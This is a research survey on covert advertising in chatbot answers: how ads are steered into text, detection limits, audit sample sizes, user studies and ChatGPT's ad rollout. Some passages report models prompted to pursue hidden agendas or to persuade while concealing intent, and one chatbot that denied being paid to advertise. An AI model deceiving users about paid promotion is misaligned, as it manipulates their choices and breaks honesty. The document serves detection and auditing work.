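P(v) is the model's original probability for token v, and P′(v) is the steered one. The boost b applies only to tokens that would continue a sponsored keyword, usually a brand or product name. All other tokens keep their original weight, and the system then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A boost of 2 raises the probability of the next part of a name from 20% to 65%, but from 1% to only 7%, so steering mostly favors names that already suit the context.

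The boost doesn't apply from the start of the name:

1. The model writes normally, while a program compares each token with an index of sponsored keywords.
2. If the model writes the first token of a keyword without a boost, the program waits for one more, since many phrases can begin with the same token.
3. If the next token also fits, the program starts to boost the tokens that continue the keyword.
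4. The boost ends when the keyword is complete, when the text goes a different way, or when the boost has faded below a set level.

A small trained module sets the strength of the boost at each token and how quickly it fades. To train it, Lin and colleagues collected steered answers and scored each one:

R = keyword reward + naturalness − departure from the original distribution

The keyword reward counts sponsored keywords relative to the answer's length. Naturalness is higher when the chosen tokens were already among the model's most likely choices. The last term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the example above, raising 20% to 65% gives a penalty of 0.42, while the same boost to a token already at 90% gives 0.11. The penalty applies only to the steered tokens, so it leaves out whatever the model goes on to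 write about the product, although the model might not have mentioned the product otherwise.

By the time the boost begins, the rest of the name is often nearly certain to follow. If "FiveThirtyEight" consisted of the tokens "Five", "Thirty" and "Eight", the program could boost only "Eight", which would probably have come next anyway. Steering could matter more where a company name might lead to several products. Something other than the boost may therefore be bringing the brands into the answers. AdSteer's input for a search query averaged 425 tokens, while a comparison method that first writes an ad-free answer used 5, presumably just the query. If the extra text describes the ads, it could prompt the model to begin the brand names before any boost.

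The result can be very hard to tell from organic text. Asked about the base rate fallacy and how politicians use it, AdSteer ends its answer by listing FiveThirtyEight, Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution as further reading. The sponsor is FiveThirtyEight, a site that analyzes political data. Each entry has a short, sober description, and nothing in the list suggests which one is the ad. An ad-free answer might well have included the site too. If so, the commercial influence would be small by Qiu and Mei's definition, and it is unclear whether a detector should flag the answer.

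The ad in another example, an answer about herbal supplements for bloating, looks easier to detect. The answer lists a sponsored product, Enzymedica BeanAssist, among its recommendations, then mentions it again in the tips and suggests that the reader "consider" it. A detector that reads the whole response could use this repetition to identify the ad.

### A benchmark that rewards being noticed

Lin and colleagues tested AdSteer on *GEM-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how well systems put ads into answers. It includes 10 general questions, a large set of real chatbot questions on travel, recipes and software, and 120 search queries. A language model scores each answer 0, 30, 60 or 90 on each of six qualities, including trust, naturalness and whether users would notice the ad.

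One of the benchmark's own methods, GI-R, adds an ad sentence where it disturbs the answer least. For an ad sentence d between sentences i and i + 1, the disturbance is

sim(i, i + 1) − [sim(i, d) + sim(d, i + 1)] / 2

where sim measures how close two sentences are in meaning. GI-R therefore minimizes the kind of break that a sentence-pair classifier looks for. That doesn't make the ad read well, since the judging model gave GI-R the lowest naturalness scores of the benchmark's four methods.

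These are some of Lin and colleagues' results for the search queries. The three versions of AdSteer differ in how many product categories have their own steering module.

| Method | Trust | Naturalness | Notice | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Chat (ad in the prompt) | 36.3 | 52.5 | 86.3 | 43 |
| GI-R (added sentence) | 34.8 | 32.5 | 82.8 | 147 |
| GIR-R (added sentence, then a rewrite) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 85.3 | 792 |
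| AdSteer, one general module | 77.3 | 74.8 | 82.0 | 582 |
| AdSteer, 5 categories | 83.5 | 72.8 | 82.5 | 575 |
| AdSteer, 127 categories | 81.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 600 |

Trust rose from about 36 to between 77 and 84. Part of the gain over Ad-Chat and GI-R may come from longer answers, in which one product takes up less of the text. Length explains the gap with GIR-R less well, because GIR-R generated more tokens in total, though that count includes both the draft and the rewrite. On the chatbot questions, AdSteer's trust scores were no better than GIR-R's. Lin and colleagues also don't report how many of AdSteer's answers contained an ad, and an answer without one would probably earn more trust.

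The notice score is highest when users would see the product and like it. An ad that nobody noticed would score badly, so stealth wasn't the aim. AdSteer's notice scores were about the same as those of the other methods.

The trust scores still offer a hint about detection. GPT-5.4-mini, the judging model, rates whether readers would suspect hidden motives or a bias towards a product, without a list of the advertised products. A high score means that it found little sign of a commercial motive, though it might do better if told to look for an ad.

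Hu and colleagues compared their judging model's scores with those of 118 people who rated 40 answers, and found a fairly strong correlation of 0.73. But those answers came from Ad-Chat and GIR-R, and Lin and colleagues used a different judging model and no human raters. Hu and colleagues want ads in answers to carry a disclosure like the "Sponsored" tag on search engines. In the reading list, only such a tag would distinguish the ad from the other entries.

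### Detectors on text without a separate ad

Lin and colleagues didn't run a detector on AdSteer's answers, and no one appears to have published such a test on text steered this way. The closest study is *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), in which models wrote answers with a hidden agenda. It covers ten types of agenda, including undisclosed promotion, political manipulation and false claims to authority. The researchers prompted two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2, to follow the agenda when certain topics came up and to answer normally otherwise. As with steered text, one model wrote the entire answer, but the influence came from instructions rather than altered word probabilities.

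They then asked larger models to judge the answers, either with a description of the type of manipulation or with only a general request to look for any. These error rates are averages over all ten types, so they may not hold for ads:

| Judging model | Missed, with description | Wrongly flagged, with description | Missed, general request | Wrongly flagged, general request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
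| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Ad detectors are built to look for ads, so the results obtained with a description of the manipulation are the better guide. Even then, if 2% of answers contained manipulation, only about 15% of GPT-4.1's warnings would be correct. Srivastav and colleagues also tried small classifiers trained on examples, but their F1 fell below 0.15 for several types of manipulation when these appeared in a new context. The agendas in this study were fairly open, and a single sponsored entry in a reading list would probably be harder to detect, but much stronger judging models are now available.

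To test a detector directly on steered text, researchers would have to collect ordinary answers that mention the same brands and check whether the detector can separate them from the steered ones. If only the steered answers mentioned FiveThirtyEight, the detector could score well just by learning the name. A product name next to its maker's name, as in "Enzymedica BeanAssist", would help the detector little, because the ordinary answers would often contain the same pair. Auditors could instead repeat a question and count how often the brand appears, without having to tell steered answers from ordinary ones, but they would need many answers to establish a small shift in probability.

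### Promotion planted in the sources

In generative engine optimization, the model passes on a promotion while faithfully summarizing the pages it retrieved, and the provider doesn't change anything. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how firms now sell this service. In its example, a retailer called ErgoChair has hired such a firm, and a user asks for the best office chair.

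1. The firm uses a language model to write many versions of the question, then texts that closely match them, so that a search is likely to retrieve one.
2. It adds claims that should lead the model to rank ErgoChair higher once the text is in its prompt.
3. It posts the material on the retailer's website and on sites that chatbots often cite, such as Reddit.
4. It keeps asking several chatbots about office chairs, records how often they mention or cite ErgoChair, and adjusts the texts.

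Academic studies mostly cover only the second step. In all five studies that Wen and colleagues compare, the researchers assume that the system has already retrieved the planted text. Four of the studies use fixed collections of documents. In the fifth, the researchers queried live chatbots, but with their own test websites. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how often planted material gets into real answers. It does seem to happen, since Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after this kind of manipulation.

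Current ad detectors may have learned to ignore planted promotion. Their "ad-free" training examples are real answers from search engines such as Copilot and Brave, and nobody checked whether the pages behind those answers were written to influence the search engines. If some were, the detectors learned to treat the resulting praise as organic. Relabelling the data would be difficult because a retailer's changes to its product page can affect an answer in the same way whether they are meant to help customers or to influence chatbots.

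The provider, which can see the retrieved pages, could remove the one that recommends ErgoChair and generate the answer again several times. If most of the new answers left out the chair, the page was probably responsible, though the provider still wouldn't know whether anyone had paid for the recommendation. And if the firm had posted similar texts on several sites, removing one page might make no difference.

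## What theory says about the limits of detection

The same sentence about the Bird & Blend bottle can be honest advice in one answer and a paid ad in another, and nobody who reads only that sentence can tell which. Detection also has a statistical limit even when ads change the wording, because the more closely answers with ads resemble organic ones, the fewer ads any detector can find without raising false alarms. Both limits apply to single answers, so an auditor who collects hundreds of answers may still find evidence of an ad campaign.

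### Payment is a fact about a contract

In its endorsement guides, the Federal Trade Commission (2025) asks for disclosure when the speaker has a connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect the endorsement's credibility. In one example, a restaurant customer gives an opinion of a new burger in a TV ad. If a sign on the door told customers about the filming, the ad has to say so, because people might praise the burger to get on television. If customers found out only after giving their opinion, the ad needs no disclosure, even if they were then offered money for the footage. The same words could therefore need disclosure in one case but not in the other.

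Another example is a blogger who reviews coffee makers independently but earns a commission when readers buy through links on the blog. The reviews need a disclosure even if the commission didn't change a word of them. Such a commission would have no influence under Qiu and Mei's definition. If a chatbot provider earned commissions on products that its model would have recommended anyway, a detector would find no influence in the answers, however many it analyzed.

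People who judge social media posts by their wording have the same problem. In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), trained annotators read the captions of 100 posts and labelled each as sponsored or not. They all gave the same label to 58. In a larger sample, they judged 37% of the posts without a disclosure to be sponsored, and a classifier found 67% of those. But the labels are the annotators' impressions, so the 67% doesn't measure what share of the paid posts the classifier found.

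Wording can still be strong evidence of an ad. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, Schnell (2026) explains that a text proves its source only if the other source could never have produced it. An ad-free assistant would rarely end an answer about coffee makers with a sales pitch for a tea bottle, so that ending makes an ad much more likely. A mention of FiveThirtyEight in a reading list is much weaker evidence.

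### A ceiling on every detector

The statistical limit on detection depends on the total variation distance between answers with ads and organic answers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) defines this distance as the most that any event's probability can differ between two sources of text. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

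Suppose that an assistant always recommends one of three products, in otherwise identical answers:

| Product recommended | Organic answers | Answers influenced by an ad |
|---|---|---|
| OXO coffee maker | 45% | 35% |
| Mason-jar brewer | 35% | 25% |
| Bird & Blend bottle | 20% | 40% |

The largest difference is in the probability of recommending the bottle, which is 20% in one case and 40% in the other, so the distance is 0.2.

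"The detector flags this answer" is also an event. Its probability is the recall among influenced answers and the false-positive rate among organic ones, so these two can't differ by more than the distance:

recall ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

If the distance is 0.2 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no detector that sees only one response can have a recall above 21%.

Recall can be much lower than this maximum. In the example, a detector that flags every recommendation of the bottle has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20%. To cut its false-positive rate to 1%, it would have to flag only one in 20 of these answers, chosen at random, and its recall would drop to 2%. If the ad had instead raised the bottle's share from 1% to 21%, the distance would still be 0.2, but the detector could reach the full 21% recall with 1% false positives. Ads for products that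 the assistant rarely mentions are therefore easier to detect than ads for popular ones, even when the distance is the same.

The ads that researchers insert into finished answers are far from this limit. On covert-rational ads by new models, Heineking and colleagues' ModernBERT token classifier had a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, so the distance must be at least 0.987. The random forest found 43% of the same ads, but a better detector could find the rest, so its failure wasn't due to any theoretical limit. Garland makes the same point about student essays, arguing that a classifier that can't separate two kinds of text may just be a poor classifier.

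Part of that large distance may exist because the answer and the inserted ad have different authors. The distance could be much smaller for ads that the model mixes into its own choice of words, but nobody has measured it.

### The debate over AI-written text

The bound comes from a debate about whether detectors can tell AI-written text from human writing. In 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used it to argue that detection would get harder as models improved. They calculated that a detector with 1% false positives and 90% recall needs a distance of at least 0.89. They also derived a limit on the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random AI-written text than to a random human one:

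AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

Here d is the distance. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When d is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether better models write more like humans by comparing text from four sizes of GPT-2 with text from the web. There are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly, so the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the order in which the groups appeared. The difference between GPT-2's text and the web text shrank as the models grew. This evidence is limited because the method discards most of the information a detector could use, and because GPT-2 was trained to imitate web text. Developers train current chatbots to write answers that people prefer, which needn't bring them closer to human writing.

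Sadasivan and colleagues also had other models repeatedly paraphrase AI-written news passages of about 300 tokens. The passages carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. At a 1% false positive rate, a watermark detector caught 99.3% of the passages before paraphrasing and 9.7% after. People still rated most of the paraphrases highly for content and grammar.

For ads, both kinds of text come from a machine, and a better model doesn't automatically bring them closer together. But the provider controls both and can compare their probabilities, which an outsider usually can't. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) cites a result called Pinsker's inequality, which relates the distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

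total variation distance ≤ √(divergence / 2)

If a provider kept the divergence between whole answers with and without ads below 0.08, the distance couldn't exceed 0.2. The penalty in Lin and colleagues' AdSteer discourages divergence but doesn't guarantee a limit on it across the whole answer.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. To decide whether a bot runs a social media account, for example, it can read hundreds of the account's posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, even a small difference between human and machine text adds up. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows with

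(1/d²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

so halving the distance means collecting four times as many texts. If the texts depend on one another, the detector needs more, because each one adds less new information. As long as the distance isn't zero, enough texts will eventually separate the two sources.

In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large, because if the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. Something else about the paired data probably helped. In the study's other tests, longer texts were also easier to detect, even after paraphrasing.

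The two results are compatible, as Schnell explains. One describes what happens when the sources become more alike, and the other describes how much extra evidence can compensate for that similarity. For ads, reading a thousand answers can show that an assistant favours a brand, but an ad blocker still has to decide whether the one answer on the screen contains an ad.

### When nobody knows what organic text looks like

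Both 2023 papers assume two known sources, human and machine. Garland points out that universities don't know how each student writes, and that some students write much more like an AI than others. If a university wants a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the limit on detection depends on the student whose writing is closest to AI text. If that student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI text, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the distances for real students.

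Organic answers vary in a similar way. One assistant may compare products in neutral language, while another may copy phrases from the companies' websites, as Schmidt and colleagues observed. A detector for general use would have to avoid flagging the second assistant's organic answers too often, which limits how many similar-sounding ads it can catch. The task would be easier for a detector built for a single assistant, but only until that assistant's organic style changed.

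Extra evidence can get around these limits. Schnell notes that a detector has to work with a finished text, while the questioner in Alan Turing's imitation game can choose each question based on the last answer. A user could ask a chatbot about a product's drawbacks or its cheapest rival. Follow-up questions can't make the best possible test less accurate, but they might not help much if the ad instructions also cover them.

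Another option is for the provider to attach a cryptographically signed record of which parts of the text an advertiser influenced, but Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove the record is complete. An ordinary watermark for AI-written text wouldn't help, because the ad and the honest advice would both carry it.

### What a successful campaign leaves behind

None of these papers makes this argument about ads, but it follows from Garland's definition. Suppose that advertising raises the share of answers that name a brand from 20% to 30%. The probability that an answer names the brand rises by 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the answers with advertising and the organic ones is at least 0.1. An advertiser can't gain those mentions without making the answers statistically different from organic ones.

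The argument also covers ads that change only how the assistant describes a product. If a warmer description leads an extra 5 in every 100 readers to buy the product, and only the text differs, the distance between the two kinds of answer is at least 0.05. The readers act as a detector because their purchase rate differs between the two. But an auditor might not know which words led to the extra purchases, and would rarely have the sales records.

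A distance of 0.1 is little use for judging a single answer. Flagging every mention of the brand would give a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%. With enough answers, however, an auditor can detect the change in the mention rate. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed from each side, meaning the assistant under suspicion and an ad-free comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

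The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5% when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Organic mention rate | Mention rate with ads | Answers needed on each side (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |
| 1% | 11% | 85 |
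| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

If advertising caused the rise from 20% to 30%, at least 10 of every 100 answers name the brand because of it. That is at least a third of the mentions, but the auditor can't tell which ones.

Researchers have used the same reasoning to study AI use in science. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in millions of biomedical abstracts. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual figure. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of the abstracts had gone through a language model. They raised this minimum to about 11% by using groups of such words, without classifying any individual abstract.

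This minimum is only as reliable as the projection. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) calls its minimum a conditional lower bound because it assumes that word frequencies would otherwise have followed their earlier trend.

### A clean comparison

The hardest part of such a test is probably finding an ad-free comparison. An auditor could compare an assistant's answers before and after it began carrying ads, but brand preferences also change for other reasons. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories. Their answer was usually Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but tended to be Brooks when asked to recommend one.

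Parikh traced such preferences through three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each model's preference for the brands that the 102 models favoured rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage that teaches it which of two answers is better, although the training data for that stage contained almost no brand recommendations. A routine update could therefore shift a brand's share by more than 10 points without anyone paying for it.

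Comparing different companies' assistants has a similar problem. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. The gap shows that Anthropic's models favour Claude, but not whether anyone intended them to.

It would be better to compare a chatbot's answers with those of the same model without the ads. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes tests that compare the answers a model gives over the internet with samples from a trusted copy. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also uses the copy's internal scores, and can detect changes from extra training or hidden instructions. Outsiders don't have a trusted copy of most commercial chatbots. Even if they did, the tests would detect any change, including harmless ones such as storing the model's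 parameters less precisely.

A provider could also mix altered answers with ordinary ones to avoid detection by such tests. If only a tenth of answers could carry the ad, a 10-point rise would shrink to 1 point overall, and the auditor would need 25,600 answers on each side of the comparison instead of 290.

Answers also vary by chance. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) gave the same prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity. When they compared two answers to the same prompt within 24 hours, on average only 33% to 48% of the brands named in either answer appeared in both, depending on the industry. The sample-size formula allows for this randomness, but it assumes independent answers. Answers to some prompts named nearly the same brands every time, while answers to others named almost entirely different ones, so asking 29 questions ten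 times each isn't the same as asking 290 different questions.

The auditor should therefore ask both sides the same questions over the same period and compare the answers to each question. The comparison should also account for location, since *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) notes that answers vary by place as well as over time.

### Which brand, and which users

The figure of 290 answers also applies only if the auditor knows which brand to count. Checking 100 brands requires a stricter threshold for each one to limit chance findings. This raises the number of answers to about 690 on each side, which is still manageable.

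An auditor without a list can look for suspicious brands in half of the answers and measure the change in the other half. The study of Korean abstracts used this kind of split to choose its marker words, so that the choice wouldn't inflate the result. An auditor could also pool all the brands known to advertise with a provider, much as Kobak and colleagues pooled words. Pooling might reveal a general preference for advertisers even when each brand gains too little to measure.

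Personalized answers make the test much harder. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) at the company Unusual asked the same questions after different descriptions of the user, such as the founder of a small business or a buyer at a large one. Market leaders mostly stayed in the recommendations, but for mid-sized brands, up to 75% of the recommendations changed. A difference between two groups of users could therefore be ordinary tailoring. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, adding a user profile also made models favour well-known brands less.

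An advertiser could take advantage of this by paying to reach only the users most likely to buy. If an ad goes to 5% of users and raises the brand's mention rate among them from 20% to 80%, the rate across all users rises by only 3 points. An auditor with a random sample of users would need about 2,900 answers on each side of the comparison to detect the increase. If the auditor could pass for one of the targeted users, roughly a dozen would be enough.

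## What users notice, and what audits of live assistants have found

In experiments, most people don't notice when a chatbot slips ads into its answers, but the ads still change what they choose. Among live assistants, ChatGPT labels its ads and keeps them separate from the answer. No published audit appears to have confirmed a paid promotion hidden in a major assistant's answer, but the main audit so far counted ads that ChatGPT displays openly, so it could easily have missed hidden ones.

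### Readers who don't expect an ad

Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024) ran an early test in *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*. They used GPT-4 and YouChat to work brands into 100 answers, for example by asking for a subtle mention of Samsung. The 175 participants rated how informative and coherent the answers were and could add comments. The researchers then told them about the ads and had them rate the answers again.

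Before learning about the ads, 60 participants (34%) mentioned advertising in their comments. Others may have noticed it without mentioning it. Some found it odd that an answer ended by mentioning Samsung, which is the kind of break a sentence-pair classifier looks for. One reader dismissed an answer about organizing a dinner party, which named about ten brands, as obvious paid sponsorship. Readers disagreed about subtler cases, such as a recipe that included Maggi seasoning, which one person thought belonged there and another called an obvious ad. Learning about the ads barely changed the ratings. For GPT-4's answers to general questions, the average informativeness score fell from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 6.

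In *GenAI Advertising*, which later appeared as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 participants use a chatbot for tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. They told the participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. A program guessed each user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and had the model mention it. One group used an ordinary chatbot, a second got ads, and a third got ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response. About half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

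Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who got ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers assumed the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Some mistook the product links for sources. Only about 30 people used each combination of chatbot and model, so small differences in the ratings could be due to chance. The chatbot also advertised nearly eight times per conversation on average, and ads would probably be harder to notice in one that advertised less often.

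Some participants became suspicious and asked the chatbot about the ads. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, so asking may not help users much.

### What stealth costs the advertiser

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. Its 2,012 participants each picked an e-book from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books they named that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing:

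| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

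Hiding its intent to persuade made the chatbot about half as persuasive. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 41 percentage points above chance when the chatbot persuaded freely and 21 points above chance when it did so covertly. Even covert persuasion had a far larger effect than a high position in the search results.

Only 14.6% of people who used the covert version of the chatbot reported any bias. The published figures imply that about 10% reported bias when the chatbot merely listed the sponsored books first, so only about one more user in 20 noticed the hidden persuasion. Those who noticed bias usually identified the sponsored books correctly. Results were similar across the five models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

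After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could swap their book for a dollar. In the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. This may mean that people were content with their choice, or that most cared little about a book they valued at about a dollar.

### What a label changes

Labels were of limited use in both experiments. About half of the people in Tang and colleagues' labelled group didn't notice the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked it. In the book experiment, the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, but the share choosing one fell by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

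People may not mind a sponsored book if it looks as good as the others. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) instead had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale.

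A more explicit disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment with a chatbot that argued for a political position. Some participants saw only an "AI-generated" label, while others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Disclosing these instructions made the chatbot less persuasive. Nobody appears to have tried this with product recommendations, and people may guard their political opinions more closely than their taste in books.

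This matters for detectors because a detector's warning is also a label, and it is less certain than the seller's own. If people ignore "Sponsored", they may also ignore "this passage may be an ad". A blocker that deletes the ad doesn't depend on the reader's reaction.

Labels also affect where people want ads to be. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and put the same ad before, early in, late in or after the answer, with and without a label. People compared the versions in pairs and tended to prefer placements that made the ad less visible, which gives providers a reason to make ads unobtrusive. When the ad had a label, preferences shifted towards putting it at the end.

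### Do ads that fool a detector also fool people?

No published study appears to have tested detectors and unsuspecting readers on the same ads. Schmidt and colleagues came closest, but their annotators, who spotted nearly all the ads that GPT-4 had missed, were looking for advertising. Participants in the other studies had no reason to look for it, and most of them noticed little.

Detectors and people are probably both worse at catching ads that fit the question. Schmidt and colleagues' small classifiers mostly missed such ads, and Tang and colleagues' participants also accepted brands that suited the topic. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) advise users to look for disclosure text, little-known brands and sudden changes of tone. An undisclosed ad for a famous brand that fits the question would show none of these signs.

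In other cases, readers and detectors could easily differ. A token classifier can learn that an advertiser's name next to a product name is suspicious, a pattern most readers would overlook. A reader can see that a Samsung phone is irrelevant to why the sky is blue, while a detector trained on shopping questions might have learned nothing that helps it spot the ad in that answer.

Language models can't yet replace human readers in these studies. Ai and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to make the same comparisons as their human participants. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their choices when the two versions swapped places, and the models' preferences for ad positions differed from people's. This casts some doubt on the scores for AdSteer, where a smaller GPT-5.4 model judged whether users would notice an ad.

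A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to rate a mix of organic answers and answers containing Heineking and colleagues' four styles of ad, without mentioning the ads, and ask at the end whether anything seemed paid for. They could then check whether people missed the same ads as each detector.

### How ads appear in live assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI says people can avoid the ads by moving to the Plus or Pro plan, or by opting out on the Free plan. In its launch message, which EcommerceBytes reproduces, the company promised that ads would be "labeled as sponsored and visually separate from the response" and would not influence the answers. When it announced the first expansion to other countries, OpenAI (2026) repeated that answers remain "independent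 and unbiased".

The conversation influences which ads ChatGPT shows. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants over several turns, and the system then runs an auction and displays the winning ad. Qiu and Mei add that the auction weighs an ad's relevance as well as the bid. OpenAI says that advertisers never influence ChatGPT's answers.

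OpenAI's advertising rules have changed quickly. In January, *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics. By August, OpenAI was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI could accept a health advertiser and still keep its ads away from medical questions, but the current separation between ads and answers is also a company policy and could change too.

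Google shows ads by default in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and also shows them in AI Mode, its conversational search. Qiu and Mei report that the ads in AI Overviews come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports counts of ads in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT across five shopping categories. Tang and Shin list Google among the platforms that mark ads with words such as "sponsored". There is less public evidence on how clearly AI Mode separates ads from answers than on how clearly ChatGPT does. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that Claude will have no ads or unsolicited product placements.

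### What the audits counted

The most detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads is by four researchers. Three of them discuss it in a Brookings Institution article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), which looks at who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

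The ads were clearly separate from the response text. Most promoted a company rather than one of its products, and retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them.

Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. That sounds small, but over a gap of $50,000 it reduces the odds to roughly a third:

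0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The researchers found no significant difference by race, though they caution that their sample was too small to settle the question. They also can't say why income mattered. OpenAI or its advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated accounts might have had different kinds of conversation.

The audit found fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, but commercial questions attract many more. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, tested 50,006 US shopping and business prompts, and about a quarter produced an ad (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). One in seven of these ads was for the wrong topic. Search Engine Land reports that users on the free plan see an ad for roughly one in five questions, most often on travel. Asking about a brand such as Netflix sometimes brought up an ad for a competitor.

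These figures cover only displayed ads. If hidden ads followed a similar pattern, their base rate would vary roughly tenfold between types of conversation, and a detector's precision would vary with it.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

An audit that collects labelled ads can't show whether payment also affects the answers. The 127,000 conversations would probably be enough to detect a small rise in a brand's mentions, if enough of them were about products, but outsiders have no reliable ad-free answers to compare them with. Plus and Pro accounts see no displayed ads, but they may use different models, and a preference trained into a shared model would affect every plan. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* notes that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives and logs.

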